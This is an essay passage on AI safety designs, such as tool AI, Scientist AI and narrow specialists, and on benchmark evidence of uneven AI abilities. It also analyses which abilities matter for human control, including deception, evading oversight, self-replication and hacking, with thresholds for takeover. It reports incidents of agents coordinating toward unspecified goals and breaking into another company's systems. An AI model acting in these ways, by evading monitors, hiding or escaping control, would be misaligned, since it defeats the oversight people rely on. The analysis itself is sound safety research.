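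To rule out superintelligence, he would cap the computation behind any AI output at 10²⁷ operations in total and 10²⁰ operations a second. A computer running at the speed limit would reach the total in about 116 days. He estimated that training the leading models of the time took 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations, so the cap would still allow training runs at least ten times larger.

The speed limit would restrict some uses far more than others. Aguirre estimates that a model needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second to process text as fast as a person, so a model at the limit could do it 10,000 to 100,000 times as fast. But OpenAI's o3 model needed roughly 10²⁰ operations a second to solve abstract puzzles at human speed, which is already about the limit.

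Aguirre admits that caps this high probably wouldn't stop an autonomous, general and intelligent system from doing serious damage, so he relies first on liability to prevent it. Developers of systems with all three properties would have to pay for any harm, even if they had taken care, and in some cases executives could face criminal charges. Developers could get milder rules by showing that a system lacked one of the properties or that they could reliably control it. Regulators would add licences later.

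### Predictors, specialists and separate services

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposes building AI that is intelligent and general but has no goals. His non-profit, LawZero, is developing such a system, called Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how its central part would work. Bengio and his colleagues argue that today's models can acquire unwanted goals because they learn to imitate people, who have goals, and are then rewarded for answers that people like.

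The training of Scientist AI would differ in both respects. If a company's website calls a drug safe, the training data would present this as the company's claim and leave open whether the drug is safe. The predictor could then learn what companies want without imitating them. Training would score its predictions only by how well they explain a fixed set of data, never by what happens after someone uses them. Separate code that people can inspect would take any actions, and people would supply its goals. Before releasing an answer, the code would use the predictor to estimate how much the answer raises the risk of harm, and would withhold the answer if the increase were too large.

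Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. A harmful scheme would require the predictor to underestimate danger in many answers in a coordinated way, and nothing in the training rewards that. Suppose one answer in ten understates the danger because of random error. If the errors are independent, the chance that eight given answers all understate it is one in 100 million. But errors with a common cause are not independent, and the proof doesn't cover mistakes caused by missing data.

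Scientist AI is unfinished. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described researchers as still building it. The July paper gives requirements for labelling the data but no complete method. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the organisation is now researching agentic extensions, which the proof does not cover.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, would mainly limit how general AI systems are. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) proposes systems that tend to specialise in one field and have limited autonomy, so people would supply the judgement that connects one field with another. His main example is MAI-DxO, which solved 85% of a set of diagnostic puzzles from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. He writes that doctors solve about 20% of them at best. Another example is an AI companion that helps everyone learn,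 work and cope with daily life, though it is hard to see such a broad system as specialised. In *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, Albergotti (2025) reports that Suleyman accepts giving up some capability to keep people in control.

In September 2026 Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct to guide its models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It limits how the models that Microsoft builds itself may behave (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). Rules like these are a weaker safeguard than a missing ability, because a model that breaks them still has the ability to do harm. The code's web page, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, also advertises a coding agent and a reasoning model for complex problems. The agent at least keeps to one field, but the reasoning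 model doesn't look like one of Suleyman's specialists.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, described another kind of gap in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He suggested that AI could develop as a large collection of services, each with a limited task, such as translating a text. Some services would help to develop new ones, so the collection could eventually do almost anything better than people. It would not need a single agent with goals of its own to run it. People would set the goals and choose between the plans the services produced. Aguirre cites this model to support his own proposal to build capable systems out of limited parts.

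Events since 2019 fit this picture only partly. Companies connect models to separate tools, but the leading models are general. Agents that divide work among themselves can also still share goals. Bengio writes in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that agents in the incidents of 2026 coordinated "toward goals nobody had specified".

### A medicine designer without a laboratory

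An AI system might be able to design medicines but not to order materials or run a laboratory. A research team asks it for a molecule that blocks a protein involved in lung disease and is unlikely to harm the liver. The system produces 1,000 designs and predicts how each will behave. A chemist picks 20 of them, and a manager approves buying the materials. Technicians make the molecules, test them on cells and enter the results, which the system uses to improve its next designs. Much later, regulators decide whether doctors may give one of the molecules to volunteers.

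Humans give approval when the chemist picks the designs, the manager pays and the regulators rule on a trial. The chemist's choice matters most in the early rounds. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) would also have scientists choose the experiments, while AI keeps a record that links each result to the hypothesis behind it.

Now suppose the chemist cannot judge the designs, which may happen more often as AI gets further ahead. If she rejects everything she doesn't understand, she loses much of the system's value, and if she approves everything, her approval isn't a check. Her best option is probably to let experiments decide, starting with cheap tests on cells. These would expose a molecule that does nothing or kills cells, but they could miss damage that takes ten years to appear, or that the molecule would also make a good poison.

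Even a chemist who can't judge the designs offers some protection if she approves only a few. If 2 of the 1,000 designs are dangerous and she picks 20 at random, the chance that she picks at least one dangerous design is about 4%. If she takes the system's own top 20 instead, an honest and accurate ranking could bring that chance close to zero. But a system with a hidden reason to get the dangerous molecules made could rank them at the top, and she would then be certain to pick them.

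Keeping the system out of the laboratory therefore doesn't help much if it can steer the people who work there. LawZero bases agency on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, the actions open to a system. The medicine designer has few affordances but might have goals, whereas Scientist AI should have no goals even if someone connects it to a laboratory. Withholding both goals and affordances would be safer. LawZero also plans to use Scientist AI to check what other AI systems propose, which would give the chemist a second opinion.

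### Why companies would close the gaps

Each approval takes time, so a company can work faster by removing the person who gives it. How much faster depends on how long the other steps take. If making and testing a molecule takes seven days and approval takes one, removing the approval allows 14% more rounds of design. If an AI system can test a piece of code in a minute and approval takes an hour, removing the approval allows 61 times as many rounds. Companies are therefore most tempted to remove people where results are quick to check, as in much computer work.

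Researchers are trying to automate the laboratory as well. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the funding agency ARIA, describes AI systems that design experiments, run them in automated laboratories and use the results to plan the next ones. Computer-based research can already be done without people. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) presents a system that turns an idea into a finished paper by itself, and one of its papers passed peer review at a workshop. Despite its name, the system is close to the opposite of Bengio's Scientist AI.

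One reply is that customers want control too. Albergotti argues that Microsoft's business customers would be happy with average intelligence if it were extremely reliable, and that unpredictable behaviour has slowed the adoption of AI. But this reason to keep people involved weakens as AI makes fewer errors, as does the natural check that Narayanan and Kapoor hope for.

In reply, Aguirre proposes using liability to make autonomy expensive. Suppose removing human approvals would earn a company an extra $50 million a year but carry a 1% annual chance of causing $20 billion in damage. Full liability adds an expected cost of $200 million a year, so the company should keep the approvals. But if it would go bankrupt after paying $2 billion, its expected cost is only $20 million a year, and removing the approvals is profitable again. The criminal penalties Aguirre proposes would help with this,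 as would court orders to halt dangerous work. He concedes that liability is ultimately the wrong tool for large-scale risks and wants regulators to approve the most capable systems before anyone builds them.

### Joining the parts and restoring what is missing

A group of narrow systems can do what none of them could do alone, so limiting each one may not limit the group. Drexler and Aguirre welcome these combined abilities because they expect people to keep control of how the systems work together. Aguirre wants the systems to communicate in ways that people can follow, even if other ways are more efficient. People could monitor the messages among a few systems, but 20 systems can form 190 pairs, and nobody could read everything they send each other. The obvious solution is to have another AI system coordinate them, but if it also chooses what they work on, the result is very like the single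 agent that Drexler wanted to avoid.

Someone else can also restore what the developer left out. A programmer could write a short loop that asks Scientist AI which of 50 actions is most likely to make money, carries out the best one and asks again. The predictor would still have no goals, but the program as a whole would act as if it wanted money. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not prevent this kind of use. Their safety check could still block actions it judged harmful, if the programmer couldn't remove it. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human*, warns that users can probably strip out any safety measures once a developer releases a model for anyone to modify.

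Aguirre acknowledges that his own design requires something that may be hard to build, a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. In 2025 he estimated a 95% chance that existing techniques would be enough to bring AI's ability to act in pursuit of goals up to human level. He suggests training models with poor planning ability, or building systems that avoid questions about what to do. These would be real gaps in ability, and harder to undo than the medicine designer's gap. That gap is mostly a lack of permission, which anyone with a purchasing account and a connection to the laboratory's equipment could fix.

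### What each design would have to enforce

If one developer holds back, others do not have to, and a less careful rival may even get ahead as a result. Suleyman calls this a collective action problem and says solving it will require coordination between companies and governments. His own company, Microsoft, is under the same pressure. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) took his announcement as a sign that Microsoft intended to catch up in an expensive race.

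Aguirre gives the most detailed plan for enforcement. The other entries in the table follow from what each design leaves out.

| Design | What people supply | What someone would have to enforce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool AI | Whatever the missing property would have provided, such as the decision to act | Caps on computing power, strict liability and licences |
| Scientist AI | Goals and the choice of actions | Audits of its training, secure storage of the model, and a safety check that users cannot remove |
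| Humanist superintelligence | Judgement across fields | Tests that each system really is weak outside its field, and limits on its access to other tools |
| Separate AI services | Overall goals and the choice between plans | Records of which services exchange information, and a ban on agents that control them all |

Every entry in the last column would have to apply to all developers who could build a dangerous system. Aguirre thinks this is possible for computing power because so few companies make the hardware. Only ASML makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips, and TSMC makes the vast majority of the chips.

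The chips themselves could enforce part of the agreement. Each could stop working unless a regulator or the manufacturer kept renewing its licence, and could connect only to chips on an approved list. A chip could also prove roughly where it is by answering a signal. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be less than 300 kilometres away. But the United States and China would both first have to decide against building superintelligence. Countries that agreed to these measures would already have a good deal of control over AI, so the measures could help them keep that control but not gain it in the first place.

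The caps would also become less effective over time. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computing power needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same held for the most capable systems, a training run at his cap of 10²⁷ operations could after five years match one that needed about 10²⁹ at the start. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, which would affect more and more ordinary computers, or replace it with rules about what a system can do. Aguirre accepts this and argues that the time gained would still be valuable.

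## Are the gaps in AI ability closing?

Aguirre wants governments to preserve some gaps in AI ability because he expects companies to close most of them. The evidence from 2026 mostly supports that expectation for work done at a computer. The best AI score on one puzzle test rose from under 1% to over 80% in about eight months. Robots still fail at many ordinary chores, and open-ended work is hard to measure.

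### What the jaggedness index can show

The jaggedness index J is one way to track the gaps. A lower J means a model's abilities are more even. In the example from Morris and colleagues, J fell from 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro, while the average score rose from 0.49 to 1.38 standard deviations above the human average.

That example covers only mathematics and visual puzzles, and with two tasks J is half the difference between the scores. Another pair of tasks could have shown the opposite trend, and Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only to illustrate the method.

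J can also stay high after a model has overtaken the average person at both tasks. A model that scored 3 in mathematics and 0.1 on the puzzles would have a J of 1.45. Even a model with full marks on both tests would have a J of 0.47, because full marks are 2.50 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics but only 1.57 above it on the puzzles. Leading models are now close to full marks on the puzzles. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table from the foundation that runs the puzzle tests, lists 98.5% for GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and several versions of Gemini 4.

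Unevenness also matters because, as Coey (2026) points out in *On Jaggedness*, a very uneven AI's other abilities will be far beyond ours by the time its worst one reaches human level. Suppose its scores on 50 abilities, measured in human standard deviations, are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5. The lowest of 50 such scores is typically about 2.25 × 1.5 = 3.4 below the average. So when AI's worst ability matches the average person's, its average ability is 3.4 standard deviations higher, a level that only about one person in 2,700 reaches on any given ability. Waiting for AI to stop making silly mistakes before taking it seriously would therefore mean waiting much too long.

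### Puzzles that people used to win

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple video games that come with no instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and people could solve all of them. The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% when ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026.

| Model | Score with the standard setup | Score when the model keeps its reasoning |
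| --- | --- | --- |
| All leading models, March 2026 | Below 1% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 81.2% | 97.7% |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why the two columns differ. The standard setup deletes a model's private reasoning after every move, and its oldest moves once the record gets long, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh each turn. When OpenAI turned on the settings it uses in its own products, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%, so most of the apparent gap on those games came from the setup.

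ARC Prize defends the standard setup by saying that it treats every company's model alike and that models can still choose which notes to keep. That makes sense for comparing models with each other, but the second column seems fairer for comparing them with people, who don't forget their plan after every move. Even in the first column, though, scores rise from under 1% to 81%.

The score also depends on how many moves a player needs compared with a human baseline. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the baseline was originally the second-best human, which let one unlucky early choice dominate a player's score. The baseline is now the median person among those who finished the level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than that person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had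 expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after AI could solve the games, but that prediction failed within six months.

People may have kept a cost advantage for a while. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $19,000, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted. But *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) then reported a score of 75.56% from a freely available model running for nine hours on a single graphics card. Nobody trained the model on the test games. It tested ideas about the rules in short bursts of moves and recorded which ideas it had confirmed or ruled out.

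Scores on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test with static puzzles, followed a similar course. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that people succeeded in 62% of 13,405 attempts, and that leading AI systems scored under 5% when the test came out in 2025. GPT-6.2 now scores 95.8%.

These games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize warns that they don't represent the complexity of the real world. Its next test, planned for early 2027, will require AI to create new ideas (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). People may well lead on it at first. But if researchers replace each test as soon as AI passes it, there will nearly always be some test on which people lead, even while people lead in fewer and fewer abilities.

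### Easy questions that AI gets wrong

For *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote questions that almost anyone can answer but AI sometimes can't, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if people could answer it with common sense or by looking, if a wrong answer would seem absurd, and if at least one of five leading models had failed it in four tries. They then added three variants of each question, for example with different names or a different layout. The final exam has 544 questions, in 136 families of four.

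The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The consistency score is stricter, because a model has to answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, which makes 16 correct answers. The top five did this for 86% of the families on average, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, did it for 92%.

The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, kept failing the same few questions, so carelessness hardly explains its mistakes. If they had fallen at random, its 97.8% success rate would have given it only a 70% chance (0.978¹⁶) of 16 correct answers in a row, and it did better than that. Allowing it four tries at each question raised its score only to 97.9%.

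Most of the blind spots are visual. Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers came from perceptual errors, such as misjudging a direction or miscounting objects. Extra reasoning barely helps with these errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at length instead of briefly, its consistency rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones.

Newer models are closing this gap too. On visual questions, Claude Fable's consistency doubled from 31% to 62% between versions 5.1 and 5.2. OpenAI's Astra went from 74% to 90% between GPT-6 and GPT-6.2.

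The exam does not show that people are better than AI at these questions. Four people tried one question from each family without calculators or other aids, and 91% of their answers were correct, which is below the leading models' single-try scores. That figure is inflated because Kelly and colleagues had already dropped every question that fewer than three of the four solved. Before that, people got 80% right. On one question about an event that never happened, three of the four named a real treaty.

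Nobody tested people for consistency. If each human answer had an independent 91% chance of being right, a person would get 16 right in a row about a fifth of the time. People probably repeat their mistakes too, so the true rate should be higher, but it could still be lower than the best model's.

People remain well ahead of AI on a harder visual test. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,876 questions, such as how many eggs three trays can hold, and kept only those that three people all answered correctly. The best of the eight models tested, GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% of them, even though it needed only one correct answer in three tries. No model scored above 27.5% on counting. GPT-6.2 Astra was not tested, but its results on the Google exam suggest that it would do better.

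### How the choice of questions distorts the gap

Both tests exaggerate the human lead because of how the researchers chose the questions. People score 100% by design, and Su and colleagues also removed questions that models already answered reliably.

Suppose a person and an AI system each fail 100 of the same 1,000 questions, and their failures are independent. On average, the AI fails 90 questions that the person gets right. On a test made up of only those questions, the person would score 100% and the AI 0%, even though they did equally well on the full set. The scores would be reversed on a test made up of the questions that only the person failed.

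Choosing questions this way can also exaggerate how fast a gap closes. Suppose a second AI system, no better than the first, fails 100 questions at random. The test score would jump from 0% for the first system to about 90% for the second, without any progress. Real models share many weaknesses, which makes the jump smaller.

Kelly and colleagues' exam is partly protected from the first problem because 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers finished collecting questions. The second problem may have raised those models' scores a little. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, has the same weakness as evidence because its organisers tested every question on leading models and rejected any that AI could answer, according to the University of Sydney (2026). That rule partly explains the low AI scores at the exam's release in 2025.

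Other tests hide gaps. Researchers like tasks with short, definite answers because a computer can mark them, and companies can train AI on the same kind of task. Some models may also have memorised parts of a test. Margondai and colleagues describe a study in which models had to find the faulty file in a software project from a description of the problem. The models succeeded far more often with projects from a well-known programming test than with other projects. A high score on such a test is weak evidence of how well AI does work that is harder to mark.

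### Long, open-ended and physical work

According to the 2025 AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts on research tasks when both had two hours. When both had 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the AI agents. Margondai and colleagues cite this as evidence that humans lead on lengthy tasks, but those agents are now long out of date.

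OpenAI has since reached its goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. If so, people have probably lost much of the advantage that task length alone gave them. They may still be better at deciding which tasks are worth doing and judging the results when there is no clear test of success. The AI-written papers that Kapoor and colleagues' expert reviewers rejected came from this kind of open-ended research.

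AI's reliability on long tasks also lags, but perhaps not by many years. Margondai and colleagues cite a finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete half the time has doubled about every seven months since 2019. The tasks it can complete 80% of the time are about four times shorter. At that pace, AI would need two more doublings, or 14 months, to complete the longer tasks 80% of the time. If AI is equally likely to fail at every point in a task, the tasks it can complete 99% of the time are 69 times shorter than those it completes half the time. That is a lag of about three and a half years, though people aren't 99% reliable on long tasks either.

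The clearest human lead is in physical work. The 2026 AI Index found that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, Margondai and colleagues report. Figure's robots reached 56% in September, but the company tested them itself on just a few types of chore, so the two results don't show a trend.

The table separates tasks on which people lead from those on which AI leads or both do well.

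| Task | AI | People | Who is ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfamiliar video games | 81% to 100% for the best models, depending on the setup | About 48% for the average tester | AI |
| Static visual puzzles | 96% | 62% of attempts | AI |
| Google's easy questions, single try | 96% to 98% for the top five | 91% | Both do well |
| Counting and fine visual detail | 66% with three tries | 100% by design | People, by an unclear margin |
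| Well-defined research lasting days | Some tasks, under human direction | Skilled researchers can do them | Unclear |
| Open-ended research | Expert reviewers rejected the papers | Some researchers do it well | People |
| Household chores | 12% and 56% in two different tests | Most people can do them | People, clearly |

At the start of 2026, people still led in the first two rows. AI has not lost a lead in any row.

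### Reasons to expect lasting unevenness

In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, Helen Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, gave four reasons to expect lasting gaps. The first is that some work is hard to verify. Companies train AI by rewarding success, which works well when a computer can check a proof or run a program. But nobody can check a business strategy until years later. Even planning a child's summer is hard to score, because parents have to weigh dates, reviews and which camps the child's friends will attend. The contrast between AI's results in mathematics and in open-ended research fits this explanation well.

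Toner's second reason is that some context is hard to give to a machine. One of her colleagues manages research grants and has to know which official guidance is out of date and whom to phone for an exception. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that some gaps of this kind are easy to fix, since letting a model keep its reasoning tripled its score. But the whole history of a game fits in a file, while the colleague's knowledge is spread across old documents, several awkward computer systems and other people's heads.

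In other settings, such as an army or a public website, someone is trying to make the AI fail, a problem that scientists using AI don't have to worry about. Toner accepts that AI is getting harder to trick. AI's vulnerability to tricks would be a weak reason to expect a human lead, though, because fraudsters also trick people and can use AI to do it.

Finally, some work depends on hands-on experience, even when it looks as if anyone could do it remotely. Toner's husband is a chemist who builds parts for his own experiments. A senior colleague could advise him by phone, but would be drawing on 40 or 50 years of laboratory work. Toner doubts that an AI system without such experience could do as well. If she is right, slow progress in robotics could also hold AI back in some work done at a computer.

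She says lasting unevenness is consistent with AI eventually beating people at most or all things, and with its being "very, very disruptive" much sooner, so she does not conclude that people are safe. Her argument supports the gap premise for a time, but not the permanence premise. She cares more about the order in which abilities arrive, because if progress is uneven, AI's usefulness for defending computer systems or for safety research could lag behind its ability to do harm. She therefore wants people to work on those uses now instead of waiting for AI to become good at everything.

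### Could automated research fill the gaps?

Toner also describes the main argument against her view, which is that once AI can do AI research, it can work on whatever AI is still bad at until no weakness is left.

AI could begin this process without being good at every part of research. Morris and colleagues cite evidence that engineering work holds back much of machine-learning research. A model that writes excellent code could therefore speed up research even if its ideas were poor. If it also scheduled experiments and allocated computing power better, researchers could get more results from the same chips.

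OpenAI already aims to go further and have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. When OpenAI described in September how AI was speeding up the company's work, its chief scientist warned that faster progress was creating new dangers. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that he called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

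Coey doubts that there is anything special about scientific judgement, such as sensing which idea is worth pursuing, that would keep people ahead of AI. Evolution also made people good at recognising faces, using language and understanding one another, and AI has steadily caught up with or overtaken them in such skills. He thinks AI might even overtake people in science before it does in some other kinds of work. For example, it might be able to reproduce Einstein's discoveries of 1905 and still be worse than the best human at selling business software.

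The disagreement is largely about whether research can fix a weakness that nobody knows how to measure. An automated researcher has to find out whether each change made the model better. This is easy when the task is counting objects in pictures, so AI will probably catch up there soon. It is much harder for business strategy, where the lack of a measure of success keeps AI weak and would also slow down the research. People could judge the results, but that takes their time. Robots can practise in simulation, but someone still has to test them in real homes.

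Automated research should therefore close some gaps much faster than others, and could make AI's abilities more uneven before it makes them more even. For example, if it made progress ten times faster where success is easy to measure but only twice as fast elsewhere, a gap that would otherwise have lasted ten years would close in one year where success is easy to measure and in five where it isn't.

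## Which abilities decide who is in control?

If AI catches up in some abilities years before others, it matters which abilities control depends on. To stay in control, people have to notice what AI systems are doing, decide what to do about it, agree among themselves and act in time. An AI system that escaped control would need to be able to plan, hack and hide, but it could still be very bad at doing laundry and counting eggs. In July 2026, AI agents broke into another company's computers using only a few abilities, and the people who stopped them did not have to be better hackers than the agents.

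### What control requires

Chin and colleagues break control into four requirements. A person or group has to meet all four, so excelling at three does not make up for failing the fourth.

People must be able to set goals and to change them when circumstances change. This takes judgement about what is possible, and in a group it also takes the ability to agree. Chin and colleagues describe a tourist who meets severe traffic on the way to the airport. However well the tourist drives, they will lose the holiday unless they book a later flight. Similarly, a parliament that can't form a majority for anything can't set goals, however brilliant its lawmakers are. AI can make goals harder to change. An organisation that has spent heavily on a system built for one purpose may keep pursuing that purpose after it has stopped making sense.

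People also need a working *control loop*. They have to sense what is happening, decide what to do, intervene, and then sense the result. Each part has failed in a famous accident. Ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the crew lost control of the plane. Engineers on the space shuttle *Challenger* had correctly identified the risk that a seal would fail in the cold, but managers under schedule pressure decided to launch. Ayrton Senna, one of the best racing drivers in the world, could not steer after his car's steering column broke in 1994. More skill at engineering or driving would not have prevented the last two accidents.

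The third requirement is *requisite variety*, which means having enough different responses for whatever might go wrong. It takes breadth, speed and readiness. Chin and colleagues distinguish what someone can do from what they will do. For example, in 2014 the Swiss air force operated only during office hours, so however skilled its pilots were, it had to call on France and Italy when an incident happened outside those hours.

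Finally, the goals of the parts have to fit the goals of the whole, so someone has to choose good targets for the parts and notice when a target has gone wrong. The American bank Wells Fargo was accused of pushing its staff so hard to open more accounts per customer that they set up many fake ones. A bank with the country's best salespeople could fail in the same way, perhaps more easily than one with lazy salespeople.

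It is hard to give a system many ways to respond while keeping its parts well aligned. For example, a company that gives an AI agent more tools lets it handle more surprises, but the agent could also use each tool in a way the company doesn't want.

### Ashby's law

W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), published the law of requisite variety in 1956. According to this law, anyone who wants to limit the possible outcomes needs enough possible responses.

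Suppose you play rock, paper, scissors and always see your opponent's move before you make your own. With all three moves available, you win every time. If you can play only rock and paper, you still beat rock and scissors, but the best you can do against paper is a draw. If you can play only rock, your opponent decides whether you win, draw or lose.

The general rule applies when, under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. With D disturbances and R responses,

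number of distinct outcomes ≥ D / R

If there are 20 distinct responses to 100 distinct disturbances, at least one response has to deal with five or more disturbances. Each of those disturbances leads to a different outcome, so at least five distinct outcomes remain.

Suppose the disturbances are 100 moves an AI system can make, and the responses are 20 things people can do about them. People may be fine if all five outcomes are acceptable to them. But if only one outcome is acceptable, each response can produce that outcome for at most one move, so people can deal with at most 20 of the 100.

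Real responses are often much better than this, because one response can deal with many moves. Cutting the power to a computer stops almost anything a program on it might do. Shutdown is therefore extremely valuable, and the few moves it doesn't stop, such as running a copy somewhere else, matter more than all the moves it does.

A human strength helps people stay in control only if it can counter something the AI could do. Of the advantages people have now, the ability to count objects in pictures counters hardly any dangerous actions. Manual skill counters some, because a person can walk into a data centre and unplug a machine. Good judgement in open-ended work may be the most useful, since it could help people recognise a harmful plan that no test was designed to detect.

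The response also has to come in time. Chin and colleagues give the example of a security guard who passes an entrance every three minutes, which leaves an intruder two and a half minutes to force it. If a person checked every ten minutes on an AI agent that acts once a second, the agent could take 600 actions between checks, so being wiser than the agent would not be enough to control it.

### The abilities that undermine control

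The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence published in February, lists seven capabilities that could help AI systems undermine human control:

- acting autonomously, which includes making plans, using tools and pursuing long-term goals despite obstacles
- deception, or systematically producing false beliefs in others
- theory of mind, the ability to infer what people believe and want
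- situational awareness, such as knowing that a test is under way
- evading oversight, by getting round monitoring or disabling it
- persuasion
- replication and adaptation, which means making or maintaining copies or variants of itself

The list is not exhaustive, and the accompanying discussion adds the ability to attack computer systems. None of the seven abilities requires physical manipulation or vision, the areas where AI's weaknesses are clearest.

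Experts do not agree on which combination of these capabilities would be enough, or at what level. Seven capabilities give 127 possible combinations, before accounting for how strong each one has to be. This disagreement is a problem for people who expect a missing ability to protect us, because they need to know that AI can't take control without it. For example, an AI system that can hack may not need to be good at persuading people.

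The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists capability as one of three factors in whether humans lose control of an AI. The other two are a propensity to use its capabilities harmfully and a deployment environment that gives it the opportunity. The relevant features of the environment are how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach and what it has permission to do. A model that answers customers' questions in a chat window is far less dangerous than the same model with an account at a cloud computing company.

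In February the experts judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable a loss of control. Agents lost track of their progress on longer tasks and couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, repeats the judgement but cites the February review for it, so it adds little independent support. The finding about long tasks was already out of date by then, because in July agents had worked for days on a complicated project of their own.

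The experimental evidence for loss of control is limited. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies of eight properties, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, in systems available up to mid-2025. They concluded that the studies make loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points towards the risk but has serious limitations, not that the risk is small. None of the studies gave strong reason to think that its results would hold outside the experiment. On balance, the evidence on situational awareness pointed away from the risk, partly because a model that correctly answers questions about itself may just have memorised the answers.

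Uuk and colleagues add that strong evidence about the most dangerous properties may be impossible to get responsibly. The most convincing test of whether an AI system can escape human control would be to let it try. So the lack of such evidence shouldn't be very reassuring.

### How large an advantage AI would need

How many of these abilities an AI needs depends on what it would have to do with them. Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018) distinguishes two thresholds. An AI with a *decisive strategic advantage*, Bostrom's term, could achieve complete world domination. An AI with a *major strategic advantage* could cause a catastrophe for human society, such as killing ten million people or more, but might not be able to take over.

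A small country with a few nuclear weapons is a fair comparison. Larger countries have to take its demands seriously because it could kill millions of people, even though it could not conquer the world and other countries outdo it at nearly everything.

Bostrom's superpowers, each of which exceeds the abilities of the rest of civilisation, suit the higher threshold. An AI system could reach the lower one with far weaker abilities, perhaps with hacking alone if power grids and hospitals were badly defended. People would still run most of their affairs, but they would have lost control of something very important. Much of the danger would therefore remain even if AI could not defeat all of humanity.

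### When control could go suddenly

A *decisive ability* is one that strongly affects who prevails in a conflict over control. Planning and hacking are probably decisive, while ironing isn't. For people to lose control suddenly, such abilities have to come together with three other conditions:

1. AI has enough of the decisive abilities.
2. It tends to act against what people intend, because its training gave it the wrong goals or because somebody told it to.
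3. It has access to computers, money, people or machines that matter.
4. People's means of noticing, correcting and stopping it are weak.

The first three correspond to the factors in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, include weak safeguards in a similar list. They also point out that fairly limited systems can be hard to control if companies deploy enough of them or connect them to important decisions.

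Since all four conditions have to hold, people can protect themselves by preventing any one of them. But the conditions are not independent. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each has a 30% chance of holding. If they were independent, the chance of all four would be 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. Now suppose that an AI system with the decisive abilities can often hack its way to access and hide from its monitors, so that having those abilities raises the chances of access and of weak correction to 80% each. The chance of all four is then 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 5.8%, roughly seven times as high. Hacking and concealment deserve more attention than most abilities because they can help bring about the other conditions.

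Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gap between what AI can do and people's capacity to control it. They note that a widening gap doesn't mean control has failed, because existing safeguards may be stronger than they need to be. Nobody can say how much stronger, because there is no common scale for AI's abilities and people's capacity to control it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

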